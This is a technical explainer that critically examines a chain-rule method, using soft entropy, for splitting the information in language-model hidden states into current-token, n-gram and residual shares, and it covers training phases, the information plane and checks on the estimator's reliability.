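Let $x$ stand for a label of width $n$, and $P(x)$ for the fraction of positions that have it. The information that labels of this width provide is

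$$I_n = H(Z) - \sum_x P(x)\, H(Z \mid x)$$

By the chain rule, subtracting successive values gives the share of the n-th token back, and the widest label gives the residual:

$$\phi(n) = \frac{I_n - I_{n-1}}{H(Z)}, \qquad I_0 = 0, \qquad \phi_{\text{residual}} = 1 - \frac{I_4}{H(Z)}$$

In the example, the current token divides the eight states into two groups of four. The "bank" states have average shares of 0.55, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.07, with an entropy of 1.65 bits. The "light" states have 0.14, 0, 0.25 and 0.62, with an entropy of 1.32 bits. The two entropies average 1.49 bits, so knowing the current token removes 0.38 of the original 1.87 bits.

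Adding the previous token gives four groups of two: "river bank", "the bank", "the light" and "red light". Their entropies are 1.57, 1.11, 1.00 and 0.84 bits, with a mean of 1.13. The third token back separates "the river bank" from "a river bank", and the fourth separates fishing at the bank from working there.

| Label | Groups | Entropy left (bits) | Information added (bits) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
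| None | 1 | 1.87 | | |
| Current token | 2 | 1.49 | 0.38 | 20.5% |
| Last two tokens | 4 | 1.13 | 0.36 | 19.0% |
| Last three tokens | 5 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 9.8% |
| Last four tokens | 6 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 3.6% |
| Residual | | | 0.88 | 47.1% |

Local context accounts for 52.9% of the entropy in this invented model. The calculation is in bits, but normalised entropies would give the same shares because the factor of $\log m$ cancels.

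Longer context accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the remaining 47.1%. States 5 and 6 follow the same four tokens but point in different directions, so something earlier in the text must have made the difference. The other 45 points come from the softmax, which divides each state's shares between two directions. Even a group with a single member therefore has an entropy of 0.84 bits, and no label, however wide, can remove it.

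Real measurements have such a floor too. With 100 directions and the calibrated temperature, the normalised entropy of a single hidden state is about 0.4 by a rough calculation, compared with a maximum of 1 for a whole sample. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the residual likely reflects finer distinctions from the rest of the 512-token window, but this can explain only part of the residual, because some of it comes from the floor.

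The paper's formula for the residual, just below the chain rule with the misprinted $X$, omits the division by $H(Z)$ needed to make the residual and the shares add up to 1. An older version of the formula in the thesis includes the division but omits the subtraction, although the surrounding text describes both.

### Reasons for the settings

The number of reference directions affects the values more than their pattern over training. In binning, more bins generally mean lower mutual information, because similar vectors fall into different bins more often. Conklin and colleagues see a mild form of this with soft entropy. When they measured OLMo 2 7B checkpoints with 50 directions instead of 100, the mutual information with the current token was slightly higher, but its rise and fall over training looked the same. Graded shares reduce the effect because two similar states can't end up in entirely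 separate categories. Dividing by $\log m$ also makes different settings easier to compare, which is the reason given in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026), where the estimator is applied to networks that solve optimisation problems rather than predict text. The test with 50 directions shows that the values still depend on the setting, so a comparison between checkpoints should keep the number fixed. It is also sensible to keep the same random directions, so that a new draw isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

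Conklin's thesis gives some evidence that the soft entropy estimator measures entropy. Conklin drew samples from 1,000 random normal distributions at each of several sizes, from 16 to 256 dimensions. The true differential entropy of a normal distribution is known, so Conklin could convert each estimate to the same scale and check the error. With only 100 samples, soft entropy was more accurate than either binning or clustering. Binning tended to underestimate entropy, and clustering tended to overestimate it. In the higher dimensions, clustering was slightly more accurate than soft entropy but took much more computation.

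Conklin presents this as a sanity check, and it seems to be no more than that. Hidden states probably do not follow a normal distribution, the conversion can introduce errors, and 256 dimensions is far fewer than 4,096. The test also checks total entropy, whereas the split depends on differences between entropies within groups, many of them small.

The standard sample is 10,000 texts from C4, each cut to at most 512 tokens, which gives up to 5.1 million hidden states per layer. C4 makes up a substantial part of OLMo 2's training data, so the measurement shows how the model represents the kind of text it was trained on. Conklin and colleagues varied the sample size and found that estimates for one, two and three tokens begin to stabilize by 5,000 texts. Estimates for four tokens are less reliable because many quadgrams are rare, and Conklin and colleagues include these estimates mainly for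 reference. They also repeated the token-level measurement on Tulu, a dataset for tuning models after pre-training, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. The mutual information was higher on both than on C4, and it went through the same two phases over training.

The estimated entropy of a model's hidden states applies only to the particular sample of text used, and isn't presented as their true entropy. This is enough to follow a model through training if every checkpoint processes the same texts. Shares measured on C4 and Wikipedia are not comparable, even for the same checkpoint.

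Averaging over layers gives a single number for comparing models of different depths. Earlier studies usually reported each layer separately, which Conklin found hard to interpret across models. But the average hides which layers hold the information. A model whose lower layers mostly reflected the current token and whose upper layers mostly reflected longer context could have the same average as a model in which every layer reflected a mixture. The shares are also ratios of two averages, so layers with more entropy have more influence. The calculation already produces a value for each layer, so saving these values takes no extra computation.

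Weighting each label by its frequency makes the result a mutual information. The thesis used a plain mean instead, in which a token that occurs twice counts as much as "the". With a plain mean, the chain rule fails. Suppose a sample contains only the tokens "the" and "Angeles". The states for "the" have an entropy of 0.90 and fall into 99 bigrams with entropies of 0.85 each, while "Angeles" occurs in a single bigram with an entropy of 0.40. The plain mean is 0.65 over the two tokens but about 0.85 over the 100 bigrams. The finer labels would seem to leave more uncertainty than the coarser ones, and the share of the previous token would be negative.

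Frequency weights rule this out. The average shares for "the" are then exactly the weighted average of the shares for its bigrams, and mixing distributions cannot give an entropy below the weighted average of their entropies. But with these weights, a small number of very common tokens largely determine the result. Conklin and colleagues therefore ran the main OLMo 2 measurements with and without frequency weights, and the same two phases appeared. That supports the general pattern over training, but it doesn't make the shares in the thesis comparable with those in the later paper.

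The chain starts with the current token partly for convenience, because the groups then nest and each further token only subdivides them. This order also fits how a transformer works, since the later steps measure what attention has added from earlier positions. The drawback, as described in the first section, is that any overlap between neighbouring tokens counts towards the current one.

The widths stop at four because longer n-grams are too rare to give reliable averages and too numerous to store. Every label needs its own running total of 100 shares at every layer. If a sample contained 2.5 million different quadgrams, the totals for OLMo 2 32B would take up 16 billion numbers for that width alone.

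### What it costs

Almost all the computing time goes into running the text through the model, which any measurement of hidden states would require. Soft entropy adds a dot product and a softmax for each state. Conklin and colleagues report that processing the 10,000 texts takes about 10 minutes on two Nvidia H100 GPUs for the smallest models, and 40 minutes on four or 70 minutes on eight for larger ones.

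Each checkpoint takes between a third of a GPU-hour and a little over nine GPU-hours. Following a small model through 150 checkpoints would take about 50 GPU-hours, and one of the largest about 1,400. The whole study, which covered several series of checkpoints and dozens of finished models, used roughly 3,600 GPU-hours.

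## What the split shows across checkpoints and model sizes

Conklin and colleagues report that labels of up to four tokens explain most of the information in the hidden states of OLMo 2 at 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They think this likely reflects the locality of language itself. The finding is consistent with the text baseline, where the nearest few tokens also contribute the most.

N-gram labels probably explain only slightly more than half of the total. The paper plots the shares without listing their values, but no label can remove the estimator's floor of about 0.4, and the total cannot exceed 1, so the labels should explain at most about 60% of it.

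A similar calculation gives an upper limit on the current token's share. Among the finished models in the study, the current token contributes at most 0.15 on the same scale. For the model with that maximum, adding the floor of 0.4 gives a total of at least 0.55, so the current token accounts for at most about 27% of it. If local context makes up a majority, the three tokens before the current one must therefore contribute a large part.

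The 1B model has a larger share of information about the current token, and a smaller share about context, than the 7B and 32B models.

### The first steps of training

Conklin's thesis examines in more detail how the shares form, using five versions of Pythia 410M with different random starting weights. The analysis uses 256,000 Wikipedia sentences and labels of up to three tokens.

Early in the first thousand steps, the hidden states concentrate in fewer directions and the residual reaches 75%. The current token's share then rises steadily. After that, the hidden states reflect more and more of the context over a long period.

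The model has learned very little at this stage, so the residual of 75% can hardly mean that it has learned to use distant text. A simpler explanation is that the residual rises as the total entropy falls towards the estimator's floor, because the floor then makes up more of the total. The figure is also not comparable with the OLMo 2 shares, since the thesis uses a plain mean over labels and a fixed temperature.

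The thesis found a similar order in BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. During the first 100,000 of 2 million steps, different tokens move into separate regions of the space. Later these regions overlap more, while different bigrams and trigrams become easier to tell apart. A token's hidden states must spread out to differ by context. The BERT checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart, too far to show whether the early concentration also happens in BERT.

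### The information plane

The shares describe how hidden states relate to the preceding text. Conklin and colleagues also measure how much information the same hidden states carry about the following text. They compare the two quantities in a plot called the information plane, with information about preceding text, $I(X;Z)$, on the horizontal axis and information about following text, $I(Y;Z)$, on the vertical axis. They call the first complexity and the second expressivity. Both axes use labels of the same width, so a trigram plot uses the last three tokens for $X$ and the next three for $Y$.

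The plane comes from the information bottleneck, a theory of lossy compression that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek published in 2000. Lossy compression saves space by discarding details that don't matter for a purpose. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, gives the example of a JPEG, which reduces a 25-megabyte photo to about 3 megabytes by dropping colour variations that people don't notice. For a language model, the purpose is prediction. The best hidden states in this theory minimise

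$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the following text is worth.

Suppose "Monday" and "Tuesday" are equally common in some text and the same words follow both. A model that gives them different hidden states keeps 1 bit that is useless for prediction. If training merges the two states, $I(X;Z)$ falls by 1 bit and $I(Y;Z)$ stays the same, so the point on the plane moves straight left.

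A model can only move so far left on the plane, because its hidden states get all their information about the following text from the preceding text. $I(Y;Z)$ therefore cannot exceed $I(X;Z)$, and the limit is the diagonal where the two are equal. Conklin and colleagues measure how close a model is to this line with the ratio $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$, which they call optimality. A ratio of 1 means that the hidden states contain as much information about the following text as about the preceding text.

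The diagonal is a simplified version of the true limit on compression, which can lie below it for a given text and must level off once the hidden states contain all the information that the preceding text gives about the following text. Conklin and colleagues could calculate the true limit only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, using 300,000 sentences from C4. For the largest vocabulary, the limit levelled off at 0.7 on the normalised scale, far above the 0.15 that finished models reach.

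A more serious problem is that the argument for the diagonal requires $X$ to be all the preceding text, but the measurements use only the last few tokens. A hidden state also contains information from further back, some of which helps predict what comes next, so $I(Y;Z)$ could exceed the measured $I(X;Z)$ even if the estimates had no error. Some quadgram estimates do lie above the diagonal, which the paper attributes to noise from sparse data. For short labels, the ratio is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how far each one is from a strict optimum.

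### Expansion, then compression

The path of OLMo 2 7B across the plane has two phases. With single-token labels, information about the preceding and following tokens first rises together. Then, for most of pre-training, information about the preceding token falls slowly while information about the following token stays about the same. The path goes up and to the right, then turns left. Bhatia (2026) recounts in *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting* that Conklin recognised the shape as a 7.

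The turn comes as the model's loss on C4 begins to flatten. Researchers first described these phases in small image classifiers, whose loss could stop falling because they trained on the same images many times. Language models usually see each text once and their loss keeps falling slowly, so the transition is more gradual.

Both phases appear at every label width from one to four tokens. But with wider labels, the second phase reduces information about both the preceding and the following text, and the model ends closer to the diagonal.

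Conklin and colleagues suggest that this happens because longer stretches of preceding and following text are hard to tell apart. An adjective usually comes after a word like "the" and before a noun, so the single tokens on its two sides tend to be of different kinds, but a phrase of three or four tokens could often appear on either side. They argue that if the two sides have nearly the same distribution, a model can't easily compress one without compressing the other.

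This can only be part of the explanation. Two dice have the same distribution, but forgetting how one landed doesn't affect what you know about the other. The preceding and following phrases must also share information, perhaps about the topic or style.

Rare labels could produce the same pattern. If a quadgram occurs only once in the sample, its conditional entropy is the estimator's floor, whether the quadgram comes before or after the hidden state. When most labels are this rare, both axes show roughly the total entropy minus the floor. Any fall in total entropy then lowers both, and the ratio moves towards 1 regardless of what the model has learned. This is less of a concern for bigrams, which occur more often.

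Compression on the plane also does not necessarily mean a smaller share. If the total entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.75 and information about the current token falls from 0.120 to 0.105, the current token's share rises from 13.3% to 14%. Interpreting a change in a share therefore requires the total entropy at both checkpoints.

### Models that don't compress

OLMo 2 1B completes the expansion phase but never settles into compression. With trigram labels, its path moves back and forth and drifts slowly away from the diagonal, whereas the 7B and 32B models approach it. Like OLMo 2 1B, SmolLM2 1.7B has phases of expansion and compression but doesn't get close to the diagonal. The two smaller SmolLM2 models show little compression, though their checkpoints start so late that part of the pattern may be missing.

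Conklin and colleagues conclude that small models struggle to compress, and Bhatia's article links this to a drop in performance below about 7 billion parameters. The Pythia models don't fit a fixed size threshold, since the 1.4B model goes through both phases while the larger 6.9B model is still expanding late in training.

The amount of training data per parameter gives a more consistent order.

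| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Later part of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | about 43 | Still expanding |
| OLMo 2 32B | up to 6.6 trillion | about 200 | Compresses |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.3 trillion | about 210 | Compresses |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | about 570 | Compresses |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | about 4,000 | Oscillates and drifts away |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | about 6,500 | Stays away from the diagonal |

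Conklin and colleagues suggest that Pythia 6.9B did not reach the second phase because it was undertrained. They also suggest that a model needs a certain size to represent data of a given complexity compactly, so the training text may have been too varied for the small models. Pythia 410M, which was trained on about 730 tokens per parameter, is consistent with the undertraining explanation, since the thesis found that its total entropy falls later in training.

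Six or seven models are too few to establish a rule, especially because the three families also differ in their data and training methods. A cleaner test would be to train one model size on the same data for much longer and check whether compression appears and then breaks down.

### The older dispute about compression

Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that deep networks first fit their training data and then compress their inputs. Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in their digit classifiers and argued that compression helps networks generalise to data outside the training set.

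Andrew Saxe, Yamini Bansal and colleagues disputed this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019). They found that compression depended on the network's nonlinearity, the function each unit applies to its input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used tanh, whose output levels off at 1 and −1. As the weights grow during training, more outputs end up close to one of these values and fall into the same bins, so the measured information drops because of the function's shape. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues argued in the same year that networks can generalise without compressing.

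The OLMo 2 results show a similar pattern in large transformers, measured with a different estimator. The tanh explanation doesn't directly apply, because a transformer's hidden states don't pass through a function that levels off at both ends, and soft entropy ignores their length. But the study doesn't vary the nonlinearity alone, so it can't identify what causes the compression. It also doesn't test whether good performance requires compression.

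It is also debatable how much the model forgets. Differences between inputs may remain late in training but be too small for soft entropy to detect with 100 reference directions. For example, if one shared direction grew to dominate every hidden state, soft entropy would fall even if the smaller differences remained.

### Width and depth

Larger models usually have more layers and wider hidden states, so comparing sizes doesn't show which matters. For example, OLMo 2 32B has twice as many layers as the 7B model, and its hidden states are a quarter wider.

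Conklin's thesis first compares Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In the larger ones, context accounts for a larger share of the information and the current token for a smaller one, in agreement with the OLMo 2 results. The residual is larger too. (One figure caption says that the token share rises, which contradicts both the figure's title and the text.)

The thesis separates the effects of width and depth by comparing BERT models of different shapes. One group has 12 layers and widths from 128 to 768, and another has a width of 768 and from 2 to 12 layers. Greater width raises the share of bigram and trigram information and lowers that of the current token. Greater depth has the same effects, but much more weakly, and mainly raises the residual. Wider models also separate different bigrams and trigrams better, while depth makes no clear difference.

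Conklin suggests that deeper models may represent more abstract information about grammar and meaning, which n-gram labels can't capture. This is plausible, but a larger residual doesn't show what the extra information is. Averaging over layers may also make the residual larger. Most layers in a 12-layer model are further from the token embeddings than any layer of a 2-layer model, so their hidden states can include more information from the rest of the sentence.

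The result for width depends on the thesis's choice to compare 32-number pieces of the hidden states. A piece is a quarter of the hidden state in the narrowest model but only one twenty-fourth in the widest. If wide models spread information across more dimensions, the pieces could give different shares from the whole hidden state. Repeating the comparison with the later calibrated temperature would avoid cutting up the hidden states.

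### Context and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also tested whether the measurements predict how well finished models perform. For 47 models from six families, they compared measurements on C4 with average scores on six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, science and following instructions. They used Spearman correlation, which compares how the models rank on two quantities.

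| Measurement with single-token labels | Correlation with average score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the preceding text | −0.38 | 0.006 |
| Information about the following text | 0.08 | 0.575 |
| Ratio of following to preceding | 0.52 | < 0.001 |

Better models tend to have less information about the current token and, relative to that amount, more about the following text. The current token's share also correlates negatively with model quality, while the bigram, trigram and quadgram shares correlate positively. These correlations are partly the same finding, because the shares and the residual add up to 1, so a smaller share for the current token means that another share or the residual must be larger.

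The ratio has a correlation of only 0.07 with scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as word limits. The strongest predictor of the average score is how much information the hidden states contain about which of two answers people preferred. Its correlation with the average score is 0.76, and it is unrelated to local context.

A correlation across model families can show that the measurement tracks a difference between good and bad models, but not that reducing the current token's share would improve a model. Better models are often larger, and larger models have smaller token shares anyway. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations that account for parameter count, but the families also differ in training data and tokenizers. For example, a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary divides the same text into more distinct labels, which can change the token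 share even if the models learned the same things. Models from the same family are also similar to each other, so 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent cases would.

The thesis makes a better-controlled comparison, using 25 BERT models that differ only in their random seed. It measures each model's shares after pre-training and compares them with the model's scores after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. A larger current-token share sometimes goes with higher scores.

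On SST-2, where a model decides whether a sentence is positive or negative, scores correlate with the current token's share (0.25) but not with the context share (−0.05). On QNLI, which requires comparing two texts, scores correlate with the context share (0.41) but not significantly with the current token's share (−0.14). The difference makes sense, since single words like "wonderful" or "dull" often reveal a sentence's sentiment, while comparing two texts requires knowing how their words fit together.

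The evidence is weaker than it looks from the printed p-values. They match a sample of 125, which counts five fine-tuned versions of each of the 25 models, but there are only 25 separate measurements of the shares. With a sample of 25, the same correlations would give p-values of about 0.04 for QNLI and 0.23 for SST-2. Averaging the five scores for each model would remove some noise and might strengthen the correlations.

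## Checking whether the split can be trusted

Conklin and colleagues conclude that local context accounts for most of the information in OLMo 2's hidden states. Part of any such figure comes from the estimator and the sample rather than the model. Some of these errors raise the local share and others lower it, and most take little work to check.

### Rare labels look informative

If a label occurs only once, its estimated conditional entropy is the lowest value the estimator can return. The label therefore seems to explain as much of the hidden state as any label could, even if the two are unrelated.

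All entropy estimates from small samples have this problem. *To BEE or Not to BEE* (La Torre, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual approximation for plain counting. With $m$ possible values and $N$ samples, the estimate falls short of the true entropy by about $(m-1)/2N$ nats.

Suppose hidden states fall into four equally likely regions whatever the label is. The true entropy within every group is 2 bits, and the label provides no information. The estimates look like this:

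| Times the label occurs | Average entropy of its group (bits) | Information the label seems to provide (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| 32 | 1.93 | 0.07 |

Soft entropy reduces the error because its floor is about 0.4 rather than 0, but the error is still large. If the whole sample has a normalised entropy of 0.9, a label that occurs once appears to reduce it by 0.5. For a label that occurs $k$ times, with $k$ large, the error is at most $3/k$ by a rough calculation, or 0.03 for 100 occurrences. This worst case assumes that states with the same label spread evenly over all directions. Real states are probably more alike, which makes the error smaller.

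The entropy of the whole sample is much more reliable than the conditional entropies because it uses every position. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) uses a rule under which estimating entropy by plain counting over 100 categories requires about 230 samples. The standard sample has millions of positions, which is far more than enough for the total entropy. But each conditional entropy uses only the positions with one label, and few quadgrams occur 230 times.

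Quadgrams that occur only once can make the measured local share much too high. Suppose the total entropy is 0.9 and every quadgram really provides 0.2, or 22% of it. If half of the positions have a quadgram that occurs nowhere else, and those positions seem to provide 0.5 each, the average rises to 0.35 and the measured local share rises to 39%.

The number of times a label occurs can also be misleading if all the occurrences come from one text. For example, a phrase may occur ten times in the sample, but always in the same article about river fishing. Its hidden states will be similar because they share a topic, and information from the rest of the article will be counted as information from the phrase. It therefore helps to count how many different texts each label appears in, as well as how often it occurs.

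### Why the reported majority is exposed to this error

The current token accounts for so little that a local majority has to come mostly from wider labels, which are rarer. The floor makes this harder. Because of it, labels can explain at most 0.5 of the 0.9 total, and a majority is more than 0.45. Quadgrams would have to explain more than nine tenths of what labels can explain, leaving less than a tenth for the rest of the text.

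That may be true, but a sample in which most quadgrams occur only once would give the same result for any model. The published equations set no minimum count, so they include the labels from these quadgrams.

Conklin and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of quadgrams. They use trigrams to compare OLMo 2 sizes over training, and tokens and bigrams for their broad comparison of finished models. The estimates for these shorter labels begin to converge by 5,000 texts, which is a reasonable defence of most of their results. But their statement about the majority covers all four widths, including quadgrams, which they trust least.

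Convergence is also weaker evidence of an accurate estimate than it seems, because new rare phrases keep appearing as the sample grows and the error can shrink very slowly. If doubling the sample lowers an estimate from 0.36 to 0.35, the curve looks flat on a scale from 0 to 1, but the true value could be 0.25.

An estimate can be stable because it has reached a ceiling. Nothnagel and Geiger showed this with 1,000 samples of random binary strings. For strings of 20 fair bits, the true entropy is 20 bits, but plain counting gives only about 10, because nearly every sample is different and 1,000 samples cannot give more than $\log_2 1000$ bits. A better test is to measure at 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 texts and see how much each doubling changes the result.

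Better estimators exist for ordinary counts, and the choice of estimator matters a great deal for conditional mutual information. In La Torre and colleagues' example of a small program that classifies triangles, four estimators gave values of 0.003, 0.004, 0.018 and 0.127 nats for the same conditional mutual information, using the same 500 observations. In their simulations with 18 estimators, Chao-Shen and Chao-Wang-Jost consistently approached the true value fastest. Both need whole-number counts, so they can't be applied directly to soft entropy, which produces fractional shares.

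### Shuffling the labels

A simpler check is to shuffle the labels among the hidden states and measure how much information the shuffled labels seem to provide. Shuffling makes the labels meaningless but doesn't change how often each one occurs.

The shuffle must follow the chain rule. To test the third token back, for example, one shuffles it only among positions that have the same last two tokens. This preserves the information from those two tokens and all the group sizes. Any information the third token still appears to add is error.

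In the earlier worked example of eight hidden states for phrases ending in "bank" or "light", two states follow "river bank", one after "the river bank" and the other after "a river bank". Shuffling "the" and "a" can only swap them, so each group still contains one state. The same is true of "fish at the bank" and "work at the bank". The previous token can be shuffled in several ways, and the table gives the average over these shuffles.

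| | Measured share | Share with shuffled labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 19.0% | 12.9% | 6.1% |
| Third token back | 9.8% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Fourth token back | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0% |

Two thirds of the previous token's share would appear even if the token were irrelevant. The sample provides no evidence about whether the third and fourth tokens back matter, and finding out would take more text.

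The difference is a cautious estimate because shuffling exaggerates the error. When a label is informative, the states in its group resemble each other more than the states in a shuffled group do.

On a real model, the check requires little extra computation. Labels depend only on the text, so one can prepare the shuffled versions beforehand and add up their shares during the same run. The check mainly requires more memory, since each set of shuffled labels needs its own running totals.

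### What the residual contains

Rare labels make the residual too small, because the split attributes information from longer context to them. The estimator's floor makes the residual too large. These errors have different causes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

Removing the second one takes a single extra number. For each hidden state one computes the entropy of its own shares, $q(z)$, and then averages over all $N$ positions. Subtracting this average from the total gives the most that any label could explain:

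$$I_{\max} = H(Z) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_z H(q(z))$$

In the eight-state example, the total entropy is 1.87 bits and each state alone has 0.84 bits, so labels can explain at most 1.03 bits. The four tokens explain 0.99 bits of that. Longer context provides the other 0.04 bits, about 4% of what labels can explain, whereas the ordinary residual is 47.1%. Dividing by $I_{\max}$ instead of $H(Z)$ therefore gives more useful shares, although rare labels still distort them. It also stops the floor from raising the residual when the total entropy falls during training.

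Conklin and colleagues attribute the residual to longer context and compare a language model to a smoothed n-gram model as wide as its whole input. Conklin's thesis is more careful, allowing that the residual may include artefacts that no label could explain. Some of what remains after removing the floor might not be about earlier words either. For example, hidden states may vary with their position in the text. Until these parts are separated, the residual shouldn't be read as a measure of long-range information.

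### Exact information would not answer the question

A more basic objection to measuring information in a neural network is that the input completely determines each hidden state. Nothnagel and Geiger cite a proof that the exact mutual information between input and hidden state is infinite for networks with continuous inputs, such as images. If the activations are discrete, the mutual information equals their entropy.

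Text is discrete, so for a language model the exact value is finite. But it is still unhelpful. If two different texts never produce exactly the same hidden state, the model is injective, which means that the hidden state identifies the whole input up to that point. It then contains every earlier token, and the exact local share is just

$$\frac{H(\text{last four tokens})}{H(\text{all tokens so far})}$$

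This ratio doesn't depend on the weights. An injective model would give the same result before, during and after training, so the exact split would describe only the text.

Local context would also make up less than 4% of the exact information at the last position of a 512-token text. Four tokens from OLMo 2's vocabulary contain at most 66 bits, while the whole text contains roughly 1,800, going by the fitted floor of 0.72 bits per character on C4 and 4.79 characters per token. The same hidden states can therefore have a local share of under 4% or over 50%, depending on how finely one measures them.

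Soft entropy is a very coarse measure. With 100 directions, the entropy at each layer cannot exceed $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits. The highest value for the current token, 0.15 of that limit, is about 1 bit, although identifying one token out of 100,278 can take up to 16.6 bits. The model retains the other bits, but the estimator registers only broad differences in direction, and much of what identifies a token apparently lies in smaller ones.

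So the shares describe information at a chosen resolution. Conklin's thesis reports a related objection from Goldfeld and colleagues, that binned estimates reflect how tightly the vectors cluster more than they reflect the true entropy. Conklin accepts this and argues that clustering is enough for the purpose. Nothnagel and Geiger describe the view that the information plane of such a network shows geometry rather than information.

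Geometry is still worth measuring. Suppose that at one checkpoint the hidden states for "bank" all point in roughly the same direction, and at a later one they point in different directions after "river" and after "savings". An exact measure of information would give the same value at both checkpoints, but a coarse one would pick up the distinction only at the second. Later layers can probably use a large difference more easily than a tiny one. If the text, directions and temperature stay fixed, a change in the shares reflects a real change in how the model arranges its hidden states, but the absolute value of a share, such as "more than half", depends on the resolution.

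Nothnagel and Geiger tested whether compression still occurs without this problem by training 375 image and pattern classifiers whose measured activations could only be 0 or 1. This makes the information about the input finite, and they measured it only in layers narrow enough for the number of samples. In a large majority of the results with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. In one digit classifier, the layer ended with slightly more than $\log_2 10$ bits, which is consistent with keeping little information beyond which of the ten digits the image showed.

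This suggests that not all compression is an artefact of estimation. But the networks were far smaller than a language model, and the more compressed ones didn't consistently generalise better.

The same experiments suggest caution about the start of training. In the examples the study discusses in detail, information about the input was highest at the first measurement, whereas studies that sort real-valued activations into bins usually find that it rises at first. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that this rise occurs because small random weights produce small activations, which occupy only a few bins. Soft entropy ignores vector length, so this exact explanation doesn't apply to it. But untrained hidden states could also share a dominant direction, and if training moved them away from it, the change would look like an expansion.

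### Length, layers and order

Discarding vector length probably makes the current token's share too small. If length mainly reflects word frequency, it contains information about the current token. To see how much is missing, one can sort the lengths at each layer into ten groups and measure how much information the n-gram labels give about the group. This measurement uses ordinary counts, so the estimators that La Torre and colleagues recommend would work.

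A dominant shared direction causes a different error by lowering the total entropy. To check for this, one can subtract the average hidden state at each layer before scaling the vectors to length 1, then compare the resulting shares with the original ones. If they differ a lot, the shared direction caused much of the original pattern.

Averaging over layers can cause an error in either direction, and it can create a trend that doesn't occur in any individual layer. Suppose the current token's share is 20% in a lower layer with an entropy of 0.9, and 4% in an upper layer with an entropy of 0.5. The combined share, weighted by entropy, is 14%. If the upper layer's entropy rises to 0.9 and both layers keep their shares, the combined share falls to 12%. Someone looking only at the average would conclude that the model had shifted from the current token towards context. Plotting each layer separately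 avoids this mistake.

The order of the chain rule credits the current token with any information it shares with its neighbours, but it can also credit the previous token with information that depends on both. In "hot dog", the meaning depends on the combination, so "hot" may reveal more about the hidden state once "dog" is known than it does alone. Recalculating the split with the previous token first shows how much the order matters. Both orders give the same total for the two tokens, so the order affects the division within local context but not the local share as a whole.

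### What the published tests cover

Conklin and colleagues' tests with 50 reference directions and with other datasets both used single-token labels, which small samples affect least. The results support the two phases for the current token, but the tests didn't cover the shares of wider labels, the residual or the local majority.

Going from 100 directions to 50 is also a mild change, since it lowers the maximum entropy only from 6.6 bits to 5.6. A stricter test would use 1,000 directions, which raises the maximum to about 10 bits. More directions make rare labels a bigger problem, so the sample would have to grow too. Repeating the measurement with several random sets of directions would also help, because the variation between them shows how large a difference between checkpoints must be before it can be trusted.

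### Cases with a known answer

In any model, the split can be checked at the layer before the first attention step. A hidden state there is just the current token's embedding, so the share for earlier tokens must be exactly zero. If it isn't, the code or the labels contain a mistake.

An untrained model provides a baseline for the other layers. Its attention already mixes information from earlier positions, although it has learned nothing about language. One can run the same text through Pythia's step-0 checkpoint and later checkpoints, then compare the local shares. If the share is 55% before training and 58% afterwards, the architecture and the estimator account for most of the 58%.

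Neither case tests whether the method can recover a known mixture of local and distant information. For that, one can skip the model and construct hidden states from synthetic text:

$$z = a\,e_1(x_t) + b\,e_2(x_{t-1}) + c\,u$$

$e_1$ and $e_2$ assign a random vector to each token, and $u$ is a random vector fixed within each text. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the strength of the current token, the previous token and the rest of the text. With independent tokens from a vocabulary of ten, there are 10,000 possible quadgrams, and each occurs about 500 times in a full-sized sample, so rare labels cause almost no error. The estimated split should therefore be close to the true one at that resolution.

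The next step keeps the formula but uses the tokens of the real C4 sample. The third and fourth tokens back are still not used to construct the vectors, so their true shares are zero. Any share the method assigns them shows how much local information it would report because of rare phrases alone.

### Checklist

1. Use the same texts, tokenizer, directions and temperature for every checkpoint of a model.
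2. Check that earlier tokens have a share of zero at the embedding layer.
3. Test the method on synthetic hidden states with a known split, first with a small vocabulary and then with the real text.
4. Report how many positions have labels that occur only once, and how many labels occur in only one text.
5. Report the shares from shuffled labels beside the measured ones, and don't rely on a width where the two are about equal.
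6. Double the sample until the shares stop changing by more than the differences of interest.
7. Subtract the average entropy of a single hidden state before interpreting the residual.
8. Compare the results with an untrained model of the same architecture.
9. Plot each layer and the total entropy as well as the averaged shares.
10. Repeat the measurement with other directions, a finer resolution, another dataset and the reverse order of tokens.

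## Cross-checking by cutting the context and by probing hidden states

The chain-rule split relies on an entropy estimate, which causes its floor and its trouble with rare labels. Researchers can test how much hidden states depend on local context without estimating entropy. They can remove or scramble the distant text and measure how much the hidden states change, or they can train a probe to recover individual tokens from the hidden states.

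### Running the model on the last few tokens

If a hidden state depends only on the last five tokens, deleting everything before them should leave it unchanged. The test has five steps.

1. Run the model on a full text and save the hidden state at the final position in every layer.
2. Run it again on only the last $k$ tokens, with the usual start-of-text marker in front, and save the same states.
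3. Calculate each layer's average hidden state over many tokens and subtract it from both states.
4. Take the cosine between the two results.
5. Repeat for many texts and several values of $k$.

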